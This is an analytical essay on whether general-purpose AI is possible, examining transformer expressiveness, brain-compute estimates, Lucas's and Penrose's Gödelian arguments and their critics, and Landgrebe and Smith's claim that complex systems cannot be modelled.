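If intelligent behaviour is a function from inputs to outputs, a large enough network can apparently represent it, by the universal approximation theorem. Landgrebe and Smith agree that the capacity to represent functions is not the main obstacle, but they give three reasons the theorem doesn't establish that AGI is possible. It guarantees that suitable weights exist, but not that training on finite data will find them. It covers only bounded regions of inputs, and it assumes there is a fixed function to approximate.

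The restriction to bounded regions is mild for a machine whose sensors have a limited range. The assumption of a fixed function is more troublesome, since a person may answer the same question differently after sleeping badly or reading a book. Including the person's whole history in the input may restore a fixed function, but it makes the input enormous. The theorem also puts no practical limit on the size of the network. Dividing each of 100 inputs into ten intervals produces 10^100 combinations, far more than any network could store separately. A network can avoid storing them if the function has regularities to exploit, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that the function has any.

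A sufficiently large table of questions and answers could also represent any finite set of responses, but that is no reason to expect AI. The theorem rules out the objection that neural networks are the wrong kind of mathematical object for the job. It does not resolve the dispute over whether training can find the right function.

### What transformers can compute

Most large language models are transformers, a type of neural network that passes a text through a fixed number of layers to choose the next token (a word or part of a word). This makes long calculations difficult when each step depends on the one before. For example, a transformer might be asked for the final order of five differently coloured cups after a long list of instructions for rearranging them. If it must answer immediately, it has the same number of layers whether the list contains ten instructions or ten thousand.

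According to *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), essentially all known results show that transformers that answer immediately can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰. These are the problems that can be solved by circuits of fixed depth and reasonable size, with gates that turn on when enough of their inputs are on. Mathematicians widely conjecture, but have not proved, that the cup problem lies outside this class.

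The difficulty disappears if the transformer can write out intermediate steps, usually called a chain of thought. It writes down the order of the cups after each instruction, so it needs only the latest order and the next instruction to continue. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li and colleagues, 2024) proves that a number of steps proportional to the length of the input is enough for this problem and for every other recognition task that a machine with a fixed amount of memory can perform.

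*The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) proves that a transformer can simulate t steps of a Turing machine by writing t intermediate steps, which serve as the machine's tape. If the number of steps can grow as a power of the input's length, such transformers can solve exactly the yes-or-no problems that an ordinary computer can solve in time that grows the same way. With no limit on the number of steps, they can simulate any Turing machine.

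Like the universal approximation theorem, these results show that suitable weights exist. Some of the proofs also assume that the network's numbers become more precise as the text grows longer. Merrill and Sabharwal add that running a large transformer for so many steps is probably impractical. One result, by Jiang and colleagues and summarised in *Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2026), is about learning. For a class of transformers powerful enough to simulate any Turing machine, an idealised learning procedure will find the right rule if it receives every valid example of some length. Real training data fall far short of this, since even with only two symbols there are about 10^30 possible strings of length 100.

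The results mean that a transformer with enough room to write can in theory compute anything that any other computer can. A critic who thinks that no such system could have a particular human ability, even with the best possible weights and unlimited time, has to argue that the ability is uncomputable.

### Who has to prove what

Rapaport (2022), in *Will AI Succeed?*, argues that only a mathematical or logical proof could establish that some part of cognition is uncomputable, because computability is a mathematical notion. Many people have offered such proofs, but none has won general acceptance. Rapaport concludes that there is currently no reason to believe that AI will fail, though he allows that a valid proof may exist and that cognition may turn out to be uncomputable.

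His model is Turing's proof about the halting problem. Suppose that a program H could always determine whether a given program would stop on a given input. Somebody could write a program D that reads a program's text and uses H to determine whether that program would stop when given its own text. D runs forever if the program would stop, and stops if it wouldn't. When D receives its own text, it stops if and only if it doesn't stop. This is a contradiction, so H can't exist. A proof about cognition would have to derive a similar contradiction from the assumption that a program has some human ability.

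In his 2024 paper, Rapaport applies this standard to Landgrebe and Smith, who compare AGI to a perpetual motion machine. He distinguishes an "Epistemic Cannot" (no known mathematics can model complex systems) from a "Logical Cannot" (no mathematics ever could). In his view, they assert a Logical Cannot but give evidence only for an Epistemic one.

Rapaport is right about that difference, but he goes too far when he treats the lack of a proof as the lack of any reason. Most computer scientists believe that some problems whose solutions are easy to check can't be solved quickly, although nobody has proved it. Physicists reject perpetual motion machines because they would violate well-tested laws, not because the idea contradicts itself. A critic of AI could likewise appeal to evidence about the brain. Rapaport explicitly leaves physical limits out of his argument.

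Rapaport also raises a difficulty for his own position. "Cognition" is an informal notion, and a mathematical proof needs an exact definition. If no proof about cognition as a whole is possible, we can't infer anything from the lack of one, because there would be none whether or not cognition was computable. He suggests examining particular abilities, such as reasoning or language use, that researchers may be able to define more exactly.

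Even with an exact definition, a critic would have to show that people have the uncomputable ability. Suppose a woman correctly answered a million questions about whether programs stop. A computer could give the same answers from a table with a million entries, so her record alone couldn't prove that she was doing something no computer could do. The critic would need a reason to think she would be right in every possible case, which arguments from Gödel's theorem are meant to provide.

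The failed attempts to prove general-purpose AI impossible support its possibility only to the extent that someone would probably have found a valid proof by now. Capable people have worked on the question since J. R. Lucas published his argument in 1961, so there is probably no easy proof. This is weak evidence that cognition is computable, since some mathematical questions have stayed open for centuries.

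Anyone who claims that no machine could ever be general-purpose has to give a reason, and a list of things that present machines do badly is not enough. Chalmers's prediction that people will build human-level AI also needs positive support. Rapaport finds some in programs that already perform parts of cognition, since a program that does a task proves that the task is computable. For abilities that no program has yet matched, the lack of a disproof leaves open whether they are computable.

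### Is present hardware fast enough?

An ability could be computable and still require more computing power than anyone will ever have. In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, Carlsmith (2020) consulted more than 30 experts and used four methods to estimate how much would be enough to match the brain's performance on tasks. In a summary for Open Philanthropy, he judged it "more likely than not" that 10^15 arithmetic operations a second would be enough. This is a thousandth of Sandberg and Bostrom's figure for the simplest of their three levels of brain emulation, which is a more demanding target than matching performance.

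Frontier is about a thousand times faster than Carlsmith's figure. Nvidia's H100, a data-centre chip introduced in 2022, has a peak speed of about 10^15 operations a second at the lower precision common in AI work. If the estimate is roughly right, a single chip can do arithmetic as fast as matching the brain's abilities requires. But Carlsmith considers the figure only "more likely than not" to be enough, which leaves a substantial chance that the true requirement is higher.

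One of Carlsmith's methods estimates an upper limit on the brain's operations per second using Landauer's principle, which sets a minimum energy for erasing a bit of information. At body temperature the minimum is about 3 × 10^−21 joules, so a brain running on 17 watts could erase at most about 6 × 10^21 bits a second. If each operation in the brain's method erases at least one bit, the brain can't perform more operations per second than that, which is about 6,000 times Frontier's speed. A digital machine might need many operations to reproduce one physical event in the brain, so it could need more than this limit.

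Arithmetic speed is also only one requirement, because memory and communication between processors can limit a machine, as they do in brain simulations. The amount of arithmetic also depends on the program, just as some methods of sorting a list take fewer steps than others. A program that looked up its answers in an immense table would need very little arithmetic, but nobody could build or fill the table. Carlsmith's report therefore discusses whether an estimate should cover all possible programs, only those that resemble the brain, or only those that people could find.

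The comparison can't show that anyone will find a suitable program, or how much computing the search would take. Shulman and Bostrom's lowest estimate for rerunning evolution is 10^31 operations a second for a year. Carlsmith thinks 10^15 operations a second is probably enough to run the finished program, which is 10^16 times slower.

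## Gödel's theorem and mathematical insight

The best-known argument that people can do something no program can, even with unlimited computing power, starts from a theorem that the logician Kurt Gödel published in 1931. Roughly, any consistent machine that proves truths of arithmetic will fail to prove some of them, but a human mathematician can apparently see that one of these unproved statements is true. If so, people have a mathematical ability that no machine could match.

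### What Gödel proved

A formal system consists of axioms and rules for deriving further sentences from them, stated exactly enough for a computer to check any proof. The system is consistent if it never proves both a sentence and its negation, and complete if it always proves one or the other. Gödel's first incompleteness theorem is that no consistent formal system capable of a modest amount of arithmetic is complete. The arithmetic has to include both addition and multiplication. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems* notes that a system for addition alone can be complete.

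Gödel's proof turns statements about proofs into statements about numbers. Gödel gave each symbol a number, then combined the numbers for a sentence's symbols into a single number. For example, if the symbol 0 has the number 1 and = has the number 2, the sentence 0 = 0 can become 2^1 × 3^2 × 5^1 = 90. Factorising 90 gives back the symbols in order. A proof is a list of sentences, so it gets a number too. Given two numbers, a computer can calculate whether the first stands for a proof of the sentence the second stands for. "The system cannot prove sentence 90" therefore becomes a statement about whole numbers.

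Gödel then needed a sentence about its own number. An English example in the style of the philosopher W. V. Quine shows how a sentence can describe itself without using the word "this":

"Is unprovable when put after its own quotation" is unprovable when put after its own quotation.

If you put the quoted phrase after its own quotation, you get the whole sentence back, so the sentence means that it is itself unprovable. Gödel did the same with numbers, constructing a sentence G that the system can prove is equivalent to the statement that no number encodes a proof of G.

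Suppose the system could prove G. Some number would stand for that proof, and the system could confirm this by calculation, so it could also prove that G has a proof. That statement is equivalent to the negation of G, so the system would be inconsistent. A consistent system therefore can't prove G. G is equivalent to the statement that the system can't prove it, so G is true if the system is consistent. The system can't disprove G either, on an assumption slightly stronger than consistency. In 1936 J. Barkley Rosser used a more complicated sentence to show that consistency alone is enough.

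Another system can prove G, if only by taking it as an axiom, but that system will have an unprovable sentence of its own.

The original system can carry out much of this reasoning itself, and so prove that if it is consistent, then G is true. If it could also prove that it is consistent, it could prove G, which it cannot do if it is consistent. So no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency, which is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. Most of the dispute about minds and machines ultimately depends on this theorem.

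### Lucas's argument

Lucas (1961), in *Minds, Machines and Goedel*, argued that the first theorem proves that minds are not machines:

1. A machine has a finite number of built-in assumptions and types of operation, so the sentences it can produce as true are the theorems of some formal system.
2. If the machine is consistent and can do arithmetic, this system has a Gödel sentence, which the machine can't produce as true.
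3. A human mind can follow Gödel's proof and see that the sentence is true.
4. The mind can therefore do something that this machine can't, and the same goes for every other machine.

An engineer could add the missing sentence as an axiom, but the improved machine would have a new Gödel sentence. The engineer could also add a rule that supplied an endless series of Gödel sentences, but the rule would have to be finite, so Gödel's method would still apply to the machine that included it. Lucas compares the dispute to a game in which his opponent must specify a machine first and the mind always has the last word.

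Turing considered this kind of objection in 1950. He replied that people often give wrong answers too, and that a person who finds a question that one machine gets wrong hasn't beaten all machines at once. Lucas answers that the issue is whether minds and machines are the same, not which is superior. He argues that one question that a mind can answer and a machine must fail is enough to show a difference, although he admits that the question is trivial.

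People face similar limits on what they can consistently assert. In 1962 the philosopher C. H. Whiteley offered the sentence "Lucas cannot consistently assert this sentence". Everyone else can see that it is true, but Lucas can't say so without contradicting himself. The example shows that such limits aren't unique to machines, though it doesn't prove that Lucas is a machine.

Lucas also considers the logician Hartley Rogers's suggestion that a machine might adopt an unproved conjecture as an axiom and drop it if it led to a contradiction. He replies that the machine would have to choose its conjectures either at random, which wouldn't look intelligent, or by a rule, in which case Gödel's method would apply.

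Gödel's theorem limits what a machine can prove, but a machine that revises its answers can be right about much more. Imagine a program that is asked whether various other programs run forever. It runs each one, answering yes at first and changing its answer to no if the program stops. It will eventually settle on the right answer every time. A Gödel sentence is equivalent to the claim that a search for a proof of it runs forever, so the guessing program will also be right about the Gödel sentence of every consistent system. This doesn't violate Gödel's theorem, because the guessing program never proves that a yes is final.

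### What the mathematician has to know

The weak point in Lucas's argument is the claim that a mind can see that the Gödel sentence is true. Gödel's proof shows only that the sentence is true if the system is consistent. If a machine prints every sentence of arithmetic it can derive from its axioms, a mathematician who wants to use the proof to show that its Gödel sentence is true must first know that the axioms are consistent.

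If the axioms are the usual ones for whole numbers, Maria can easily see that they are true and that the rules lead only from truths to other truths, so the machine will never contradict itself. Lucas is therefore right in this case that she can conclude that the machine's Gödel sentence is true, though the machine will never print it.

Now suppose somebody adds the axiom that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. This is Goldbach's conjecture, open since 1742. If it is true, everything the machine prints is true, so the machine is consistent. If it is false, the machine will eventually find an exception and contradict its own axiom. So Maria can't tell whether the machine is consistent without settling the conjecture.

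*On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, I* (Koellner, 2018) makes the same point with the Riemann hypothesis, another famous open problem. Koellner adds that anyone who could tell whether any given system was consistent could also tell whether any given program would run forever. No program can do that, so a critic who assumes people have this ability has assumed the conclusion.

Finally, suppose the machine prints exactly the sentences that Maria could ever prove. Its program might be as complicated as her brain, and reading it might not help her judge whether the machine is consistent. She could still prove that if the machine is consistent, its Gödel sentence is true, but the machine can prove that too. To prove the Gödel sentence itself, she would have to prove that the machine is consistent. The machine prints whatever she can prove, so it would then have proved its own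 consistency, which only an inconsistent machine can do. So if Maria's mathematical reasoning is equivalent to that of a consistent machine, she cannot prove that machine's Gödel sentence. Gödel's theorem gives us no reason to think that she isn't in this position.

In 1960 Hilary Putnam objected to Ernest Nagel and James Newman's earlier version of the argument on the ground that the machine can prove the same conditional statement as the person. In 1967 Paul Benacerraf raised the possibility that each of us is a machine but can't find out which one.

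Lucas knew that his argument depended on our being consistent. He replies that Gödel ruled out only a formal proof of one's consistency from within one's own system, and that a mind can step outside the system and argue informally. He says that we have to assume we are consistent in order to think at all, and that we can resolve to withdraw any contradiction we find. But these reasons for assuming consistency don't prove that we are consistent. The logician Gottlob Frege would have withdrawn any contradiction he noticed in his axioms for sets, yet the axioms were inconsistent. A machine could also adopt its own consistency as a working assumption without treating it as proved.

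Putnam also suggested to Lucas that people might be inconsistent machines. In standard logic anything follows from a contradiction, so an inconsistent machine can produce every sentence, including its Gödel sentence. Lucas answers that people who contradict themselves don't go on to assert everything, and usually drop one of the conflicting claims when they notice. He compares their contradictions to a machine's malfunctions. He describes people fairly, but a defender of AI doesn't need Putnam's suggestion, because Maria may be unable to prove the Gödel sentence even if she is consistent.

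### Penrose's two arguments

Roger Penrose revived the argument in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and developed it at length in *Shadows of the Mind* (1994). His first conclusion there is more cautious than Lucas's. He argues that mathematicians don't use a "knowably sound" algorithm to find mathematical truths. A sound algorithm produces only truths, and mathematicians might still use one without being able to recognise it as sound. Koellner accepts Penrose's conclusion, as does Chalmers in *Minds, Machines, and Mathematics* (1995).

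Penrose tries to rule this out by arguing that such an algorithm would be equivalent to a set of axioms and rules, and that mathematicians could surely see that their own axioms were true and their rules valid. Chalmers replies that a simulation of a brain need not contain anything that looks like an axiom. It might take in a statement, run for a long time and output yes or no. Some set of axioms and rules would give the same results, but the rules might be as complicated as the whole simulation, and nobody could tell by inspection whether they were valid.

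Neuroscientists might one day tell Maria which program her brain runs. If she trusted her own reasoning, she could infer that the program was consistent. Chalmers points out that this wouldn't help Penrose, because Maria would be using information from outside the program. Gödel's theorem doesn't prevent a machine from using outside information to learn about its own consistency.

Penrose (1996) accepts that an unrecognisable algorithm is logically possible but calls it very far-fetched. Mathematicians can go beyond the standard axioms of set theory by applying Gödel's method to them, and our remote ancestors had no use for an algorithm that could do this. He thinks natural selection favoured a general capacity for understanding, which he takes to be uncomputable. But his opponents can also say that evolution favoured a general capacity that happened to extend to higher mathematics, and the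 usefulness of that capacity to our ancestors is no evidence that it was uncomputable.

Chalmers was more impressed by an argument late in the third chapter of *Shadows of the Mind* that doesn't require anyone to inspect the algorithm. As Penrose restates it, a mathematician considers a formal system F and reasons as follows:

1. Suppose that F captures every method of proof available to me.
2. My methods are sound, so F is sound. It remains sound if I add this supposition to it as an axiom. Call the enlarged system F′.
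3. The Gödel sentence of F′ is therefore true.
4. I have just worked this out from the supposition, so F′ should be able to prove it.
5. No sound system can prove its own Gödel sentence, so the supposition is false.

Chalmers thinks the error lies in the mathematician's certainty that her methods are sound. He uses an argument suggested by Daryl McCullough to show that such certainty can lead to a contradiction even without assuming that the mind is a computer. Suppose the mathematician is certain that she is consistent, and she considers a sentence that amounts to "I do not believe this sentence". If she believed it, she would realise that she believed it and so contradict herself. She is certain that she never contradicts herself, so she concludes that she doesn't believe the sentence. But this conclusion is equivalent to the sentence, so she now believes it and has contradicted herself.

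Penrose answers by restricting the argument to statements of the form "this program never stops." The troublesome sentence isn't of this kind, so the contradiction disappears. As an example, he describes an imaginary oracle that is always right about such statements and can safely trust itself.

The restriction avoids Chalmers's contradiction, but it doesn't show that people's trust in themselves is as well founded as the oracle's. If a robot ran on F and was as sure of its own soundness as Penrose's mathematician, it could go through the same five steps and wrongly conclude that F did not capture its methods. Penrose needs a reason to think that human mathematicians aren't making the same mistake.

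Koellner (2018), in *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, II*, finds that the argument requires a notion of truth that applies to statements about truth, where paradoxes arise easily. According to a Mathematical Association of America book review, Koellner had examined Penrose's arguments in an earlier chapter and found them inadequate, mainly because of how they idealise the human mind.

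Some people who reject Penrose's argument also doubt that the mind is a computer. In *Penrose's Gödelian argument*, the logician Solomon Feferman calls a computational model of the mind extremely implausible but says that Penrose's argument does nothing to strengthen this opinion. He lists technical errors in Penrose's book, which Penrose largely concedes, and both agree that correcting them would leave the main case unchanged. Feferman also thinks it misleading to picture mathematicians as mechanically following an algorithm until it gives an answer. This objection is about how mathematicians work, and a machine might reach the same theorems in a different way.

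### Gödel's disjunction

Gödel drew a weaker conclusion. In a 1951 lecture, he argued that either the human mind surpasses every finite machine in pure mathematics, or there are mathematical problems that the mind can never solve. Suppose that an ideal mathematician with unlimited time could prove exactly the sentences that some machine can print. She proves only truths, so the machine is consistent. By Gödel's theorem, there is then a truth that the machine never prints. She can't prove this truth either, and she can't disprove it because it is true, so a mind equivalent to a machine would face a problem it could never solve.

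Both halves of the disjunction could be true. Gödel believed that the mind is not a machine and that it can solve every mathematical problem, but he didn't claim to have proved either. He hoped the first could be proved once logicians resolved the paradoxes about concepts, such as truth, that can apply to themselves.

Koellner examines the disjunction in a formal theory called EAT, which has axioms for arithmetic, truth and what an ideal mathematician can prove. The axioms idealize the mathematician in ways that favor Lucas and Penrose. She knows every truth of pure logic, even those with more symbols than the observable universe has particles, and everything that follows logically from what she knows. She is never wrong, and she knows what she knows.

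Gödel's disjunction can be proved in EAT, but the claim that the mind is not a machine cannot. The logician William Reinhardt showed that EAT remains consistent if we add the assumption that the ideal mathematician is equivalent to a machine. Timothy Carlson showed that she can even know, without contradiction, that she is equivalent to some machine. A contradiction arises only if she knows which machine it is. Similarly, you can know that one of the tickets in a raffle will win without knowing which one.

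These results mean that a successful argument from Gödel's theorem would need stronger assumptions than EAT contains, and Koellner finds it hard to see which further assumptions Lucas and Penrose could be relying on. The results are not evidence that the mind is a machine.

### Quantum physics in the brain

Gödel thought that if the mind surpassed every machine, it probably couldn't be reduced to the brain, which he took to be a finite machine made of neurons. Penrose wants a physical explanation, so he concludes that the brain uses physics that no computer can simulate. Computers can approximate ordinary quantum systems to any accuracy, so he looks to a future theory that combines quantum mechanics with gravity. A quantum object can be in a combination of states, and Penrose proposes that gravity makes it settle into one of them by an uncomputable process. He and the anaesthetist Stuart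 Hameroff suggest that this process happens in microtubules, protein tubes that help give cells their shape, and gives rise to consciousness.

For this to work, the combinations of states would have to last long enough to affect neurons, which operate over milliseconds. The physicist Max Tegmark calculated in 2000 that interactions with surrounding molecules would destroy such combinations in microtubules within about 10^−13 seconds. Hameroff and two colleagues disputed his assumptions and calculated much longer times. Even if they last long enough, somebody would still have to show that the combinations do something uncomputable and that this contributes to mathematical reasoning. Microtubules are also found in nearly all plant and animal cells, so their presence doesn't explain why people can do mathematics.

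Chalmers observes that readers who reject the argument from Gödel's theorem have little reason to accept that physics is uncomputable. He adds that the proposal doesn't explain consciousness, because it is no clearer why quantum processes in microtubules should produce experience than why computation should.

### What machines would lack

Chalmers pointed out that even if Penrose were right about the brain, engineers might still build an artificial mind that used the same physics. Lucas also allows that people might one day build something so complex that it had a mind of its own and answered its Gödel question correctly, though he would not call it a machine.

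An ordinary computer would lack very little that general-purpose AI needs. It couldn't prove its own Gödel sentence, but drafting a contract, repairing code or learning Karakalpak doesn't require that. Lucas himself thinks that machines may be able to reproduce any particular piece of mind-like behaviour, though no single machine could reproduce them all. The loss would be small even in mathematics. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the standard axioms of set theory as more than sufficient for all ordinary mathematics, so a machine limited to those axioms could in principle prove almost everything that mathematicians prove. AI systems subject to Gödel's limits already find new proofs.

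Penrose's view would be a stronger objection to general-purpose AI if ordinary tasks also required the uncomputable understanding he describes. A computer without it might then fail at planning a journey as well as at proving its Gödel sentence. But Gödel's theorem concerns only what formal systems can prove, so evidence that ordinary tasks require this understanding would have to come from the tasks themselves.

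## The claim that complex systems cannot be modelled

One argument against AGI does start from ordinary tasks, such as holding a conversation or dealing with a surprise. Landgrebe and Smith, in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, a book that appeared in 2022 and in a second edition in 2025, argue that human intelligence comes from a complex system, that nobody can model such systems adequately, and that a computer can only run models. One of them is an AI entrepreneur with a doctorate in biochemistry, and the other is a philosopher. Their argument has six steps:

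1. An AGI would need an intelligence at least comparable to a human's.
2. The only way to engineer this is to emulate the human brain and nervous system in software.
3. To emulate a system, one needs a mathematical model that predicts its behaviour.
4. Nobody can build such a model of a complex system.
5. The human brain and nervous system form a complex system.
6. AGI is therefore impossible.

Landgrebe and Smith are materialists. They object that nobody can obtain the right model, not that the brain's physics is uncomputable, and they reply to the argument from physics in the same way. They think faster computers wouldn't help, because there would still be no adequate model to run. They distinguish between what is impossible with present technology, what is physically impossible, and what is mathematically impossible, such as solving the halting problem. They place AGI in the last group,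 and think machines can't achieve even the general intelligence of a crow.

### What makes a system complex

A mechanical watch is complicated, but a few equations predict what it will do. Landgrebe and Smith call systems of this kind logic systems and contrast them with complex systems, such as organisms and the weather. The philosopher Simon (2023), in *Review of Landgrebe and Smith (2022)*, summarises the seven features that the book attributes to a complex system:

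- Its boundary and its parts change over time, and new kinds of part can appear.
- Its parts have different functions, which affect how they interact and can change, whereas mass and velocity are enough to describe how the planets interact.
- Several of the basic physical forces act in it together.
- It is non-ergodic, which roughly means that averages don't reveal what an individual system will do.
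- An outside source of energy, such as food or sunlight, keeps it from settling into equilibrium.
- Its relation to its surroundings keeps changing, including what belongs to it and which states it can be in.
- It is chaotic, so a tiny difference at the start can become a large one later.

A computer can still model part of what a complex system does. In *Why machines do not understand*, Landgrebe and Smith (2023) compare a machine's imitation of the mind to a weather forecast, which partially imitates the weather. They accept that language models partially model language and get syntax mostly right, but deny that anyone could extend a partial model to the brain's cognitive abilities as a whole.

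One of their reasons is that intelligence requires the entire system to be working, because even a partial disturbance, such as intoxication, impairs the brain. But this shows only that some changes to the brain do a lot of harm, not that a model of the brain must include every detail. A watch stops if it loses a gear, but a good model of the watch can still leave out the metal's crystal structure.

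### Ergodicity and a losing gamble

The formal part of the case concerns ergodicity. Roughly, a process is ergodic if following one example for long enough gives the same average as looking at many examples at once. One fair die averages 3.5 over a very long series of rolls, and so does a huge collection of dice that people roll once each. For a quantity X that varies with time t, the condition is

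lim (T→∞) (1/T) ∫₀ᵀ X(t) dt = E[X].

The left side is the average of X over a single history as its length T grows without limit. The right side is the average over all possible histories, weighted by their probabilities. The process is non-ergodic if the limit doesn't exist or has some chance of differing from E[X]. What happens in a single history may then depend on where it started and what has happened since.

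Landgrebe and Smith take an example from Ole Peters's work on economics. In each round of a gamble, a player's wealth is multiplied by 1.5 or by 0.6, with equal probability. A player who starts with £100 has either £150 or £60 after one round, an average of £105. After two rounds, the four equally likely results are £225, £90, £90 and £36. The average has risen to £110.25, but three of the four results are losses.

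The average grows by 5% a round, so after 100 rounds it is 1.05^100, or about 131 times the original stake. A typical player wins 50 rounds and loses 50, and is left with (1.5 × 0.6)^50 = 0.9^50, or about 0.5% of the stake. Only about 14% of players get the 56 or more wins needed to finish ahead. The average is high because a few players become very rich.

The gamble is non-ergodic, but a program a few lines long models it exactly. It tosses a simulated coin, multiplies the player's wealth by 1.5 or 0.6, and repeats. The program can't predict which players will be lucky, but neither can anyone else. A machine could also learn the odds from past rounds and use them to find a better strategy. If a player stakes only a quarter of her wealth each time, a win multiplies her total by 1.125 and a loss multiplies it by 0.9. After 100 rounds, the typical player who does this has about 1.86 times what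 she started with.

Landgrebe and Smith anticipate this reply. They say that the example "does not generalise to real complex systems", because those systems lack the recurrent patterns needed to model them. This may be true of some systems, but then the obstacle is the lack of patterns, which non-ergodicity doesn't imply. For example, suppose a bag holds a coin with two heads and a coin with two tails, and you draw one at random and toss it forever. The average over both coins is half heads, but your coin gives either all heads or all tails. The process is therefore non-ergodic, yet after a single toss you can predict every later one.

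### From a changing world to the failure of machine learning

Most present AI systems learn from examples, and the usual theory of such learning assumes that the future resembles the past. Suppose a program learns to predict a café's daily sales from the weather. Let xᵢ be the weather on day i, yᵢ the sales that day, and f(xᵢ) the program's prediction. A loss function ℓ measures how bad each error is, for instance by squaring it. Training looks for a rule f that makes the average loss on n past days small:

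R̂(f) = (1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ).

The owner cares about the expected loss on future days, R(f) = E[ℓ(f(x), y)]. With enough data and a suitable learning method, the average loss on past days is a good estimate of this, provided that past and future days come from the same distribution. If the office block across the road closes, the same weather brings fewer customers, and a program that was accurate last year may now be badly wrong. A difference between the situations a system learned from and those it is later used in is called distribution shift.

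Landgrebe and Smith argue that this happens wherever human intelligence operates. People and their surroundings are complex and non-ergodic, so the situations a machine encounters in use will always differ from those in its training data. No sample of human behaviour can therefore be adequate, and excellent results in training don't guarantee good performance later. In a conversation, for example, each remark changes the context and may change what the speakers want, so past conversations are an unreliable guide to the next one.

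Distribution shift is a serious practical problem, but it differs from non-ergodicity. The fixed cycle of the seasons is ergodic, because over many years a quarter of the time falls in each season. A program trained only on summer data will still face a shift in winter. In the gamble, wealth is non-ergodic but the odds never change, so a program that has learned them can keep using them.

A shift also removes a guarantee, but it doesn't make failure certain. How much harm it does depends on what has changed and what the program has learned. After the office block closes, the café's customers will probably still buy more cold drinks on hot days. A program that has memorised a multiplication table up to 12 × 12 can't multiply 47 by 86, but one that has learned long multiplication can, even if those numbers weren't in its training data.

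A machine can also keep learning while it is in use. After a few weeks of lower sales, the café's program could adjust its predictions. Landgrebe and Smith observe that even a "self-learning" model behaves deterministically once its makers have trained and deployed it. But a deterministic program can follow a rule for updating itself, so that its behaviour depends on the data it has received since. Their point is strongest where a machine has no time to learn from its mistakes, such as when a driverless car encounters a new kind of hazard at speed.

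### How good a model has to be

Landgrebe and Smith count all organisms and all inanimate nature as complex systems. If nobody could usefully model any of these, much of science would be impossible. Simon mentions two recent NASA missions, one that deflected an asteroid and one that brought back samples from an asteroid. Engineers couldn't solve the relevant equations exactly, but their approximations were good enough. Landgrebe and Smith themselves make exceptions in biology for models of some features of infectious diseases and of how antibiotics act. Partial models are evidently enough for some purposes, so Landgrebe and Smith have to show that no partial model could ever be enough for general intelligence.

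According to Simon, they consider it impossible to build models whose predictions are accurate enough for the task at hand. Rapaport thinks they actually demand perfection. They write, for example, that self-driving cars need the kind of reliability that comes from mathematical proof. Nobody can prove that a human driver is safe, and Rapaport would judge the cars by whether they have fewer serious accidents in total, even if some are of new kinds. They also expect a machine without an adequate model of language to miss puns and to answer an urgent cry for help with a routine question. Rapaport replies that people sometimes miss puns and respond badly in emergencies too.

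The argument works only if "adequate" means the same thing throughout. If an adequate model must be perfect, it is plausible that nobody can build one of the brain, but an AGI wouldn't need one. Landgrebe and Smith count a machine as an AGI if it copes with the problems of the human world about as well as people do, and people are far from perfect. If an adequate model need only be good enough, an AGI might well need one, but Landgrebe and Smith would have to show that every possible model performs worse than people do.

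Their evidence comes from the models that mathematicians and scientists already have. They point out, for instance, that the standard neuroscience textbook has 1,696 pages and almost no mathematics. Because this evidence concerns existing models, Rapaport concludes that they have shown at most that the task is impossible in practice with known methods. They accept that mathematicians will discover new types of model, but say that an adequate model of a complex system would take a bigger advance than the invention of calculus. They add that Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg thought no such advance would ever come. Rapaport answers that physicists before Newton could have said the same about the mathematics they lacked, and that two great physicists can be wrong about what their successors will find.

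Rapaport also finds the definition of a complex system close to circular. If "complex" means that nobody can model the system well enough to predict it, step 4 is true by definition, but step 5 assumes what is in dispute about the brain. If "complex" means having the seven features, step 4 needs separate support. The book relies heavily on a textbook on complex systems by Stefan Thurner and colleagues, but the textbook doesn't provide that support. Rapaport quotes its statement that "complex systems are algorithmic". If so, complexity would not rule out computation, although somebody would still have to discover the rules that a brain follows.

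Rapaport adds that people can build things they can't analyse completely. Engineers build steam engines and computers, which Landgrebe and Smith give as examples of systems whose full physical behaviour can't be analysed mathematically. Adding detail can also make a model less useful. A balloonist works with the temperature and pressure of the air and would gain nothing from knowing the position of every molecule. An animal that registered everything around it would be too overwhelmed to act. For this reason, Rapaport suspects that partial models may be necessary for intelligence, as well as sufficient.

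### One hurricane or hurricanes in general

Simon finds two arguments in the book. The emulation argument is that an AGI would have to emulate the brain, a complex system that nobody can model well enough to emulate. The coping argument is that people cope with the complex systems around them, but an AGI could do so only by modelling those systems adequately, which it can't.

He thinks the emulation argument confuses copying an individual with producing another example of its kind. Forecasters can't predict weeks ahead exactly where and when a particular hurricane will reach land, but they can simulate a hurricane that forms, moves and weakens as hurricanes generally do. Likewise, being unable to predict a particular person is a problem for people who hope to survive death as a digital copy, but an AGI doesn't have to be a copy of any particular person.

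Simulating hurricanes doesn't prove that a generally intelligent mind can be simulated, and Simon says that the possibility of simulating one remains to be shown. It is also uncertain how chaotic a healthy brain is. Some neuroscientists think it operates near the boundary between order and chaos.

Landgrebe and Smith could make a weaker claim instead, that a machine must have the seven features itself. Simon replies that some programs may have them already. In the mathematician John Conway's Game of Life, each square of a grid is alive or dead. A live square survives if it has two or three live neighbours, and a dead square comes to life if it has exactly three. These rules generate patterns that move, collide and build other patterns, and often the only way to find out what a pattern will do is to run it.

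The rules of the Game of Life never change, so it is debatable whether the game has features such as the appearance of new kinds of parts. Neural networks in training may be better examples. Their settings change as they learn, a small difference can lead them to a different solution, and they can get stuck in one region of possible settings, which is a form of non-ergodicity. Simon also mentions neural organoids, clusters of living brain cells grown in a laboratory, which would have all seven features even if no digital system could. An argument against digital computers would not automatically apply to machines made from organoids.

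Complexity is not enough for intelligence. A turbulent river is complex in this sense but solves no problems. A critic who claims that the brain's complexity contributes something to intelligence that a computer could never supply would need to identify what that is.

### How people cope

The coping argument depends on how well people deal with complex systems. A family in the path of a hurricane can board up the windows or leave, but it can't stop the storm, and it relies on a forecast from an imperfect computer model to decide when to leave. Most investors don't reliably beat the stock market, with or without a computer. Simon argues that if such imperfect methods count as coping, an AGI doesn't need adequate models of everything around it either. If they don't count, people don't cope, and coping is the wrong standard for human-level intelligence.

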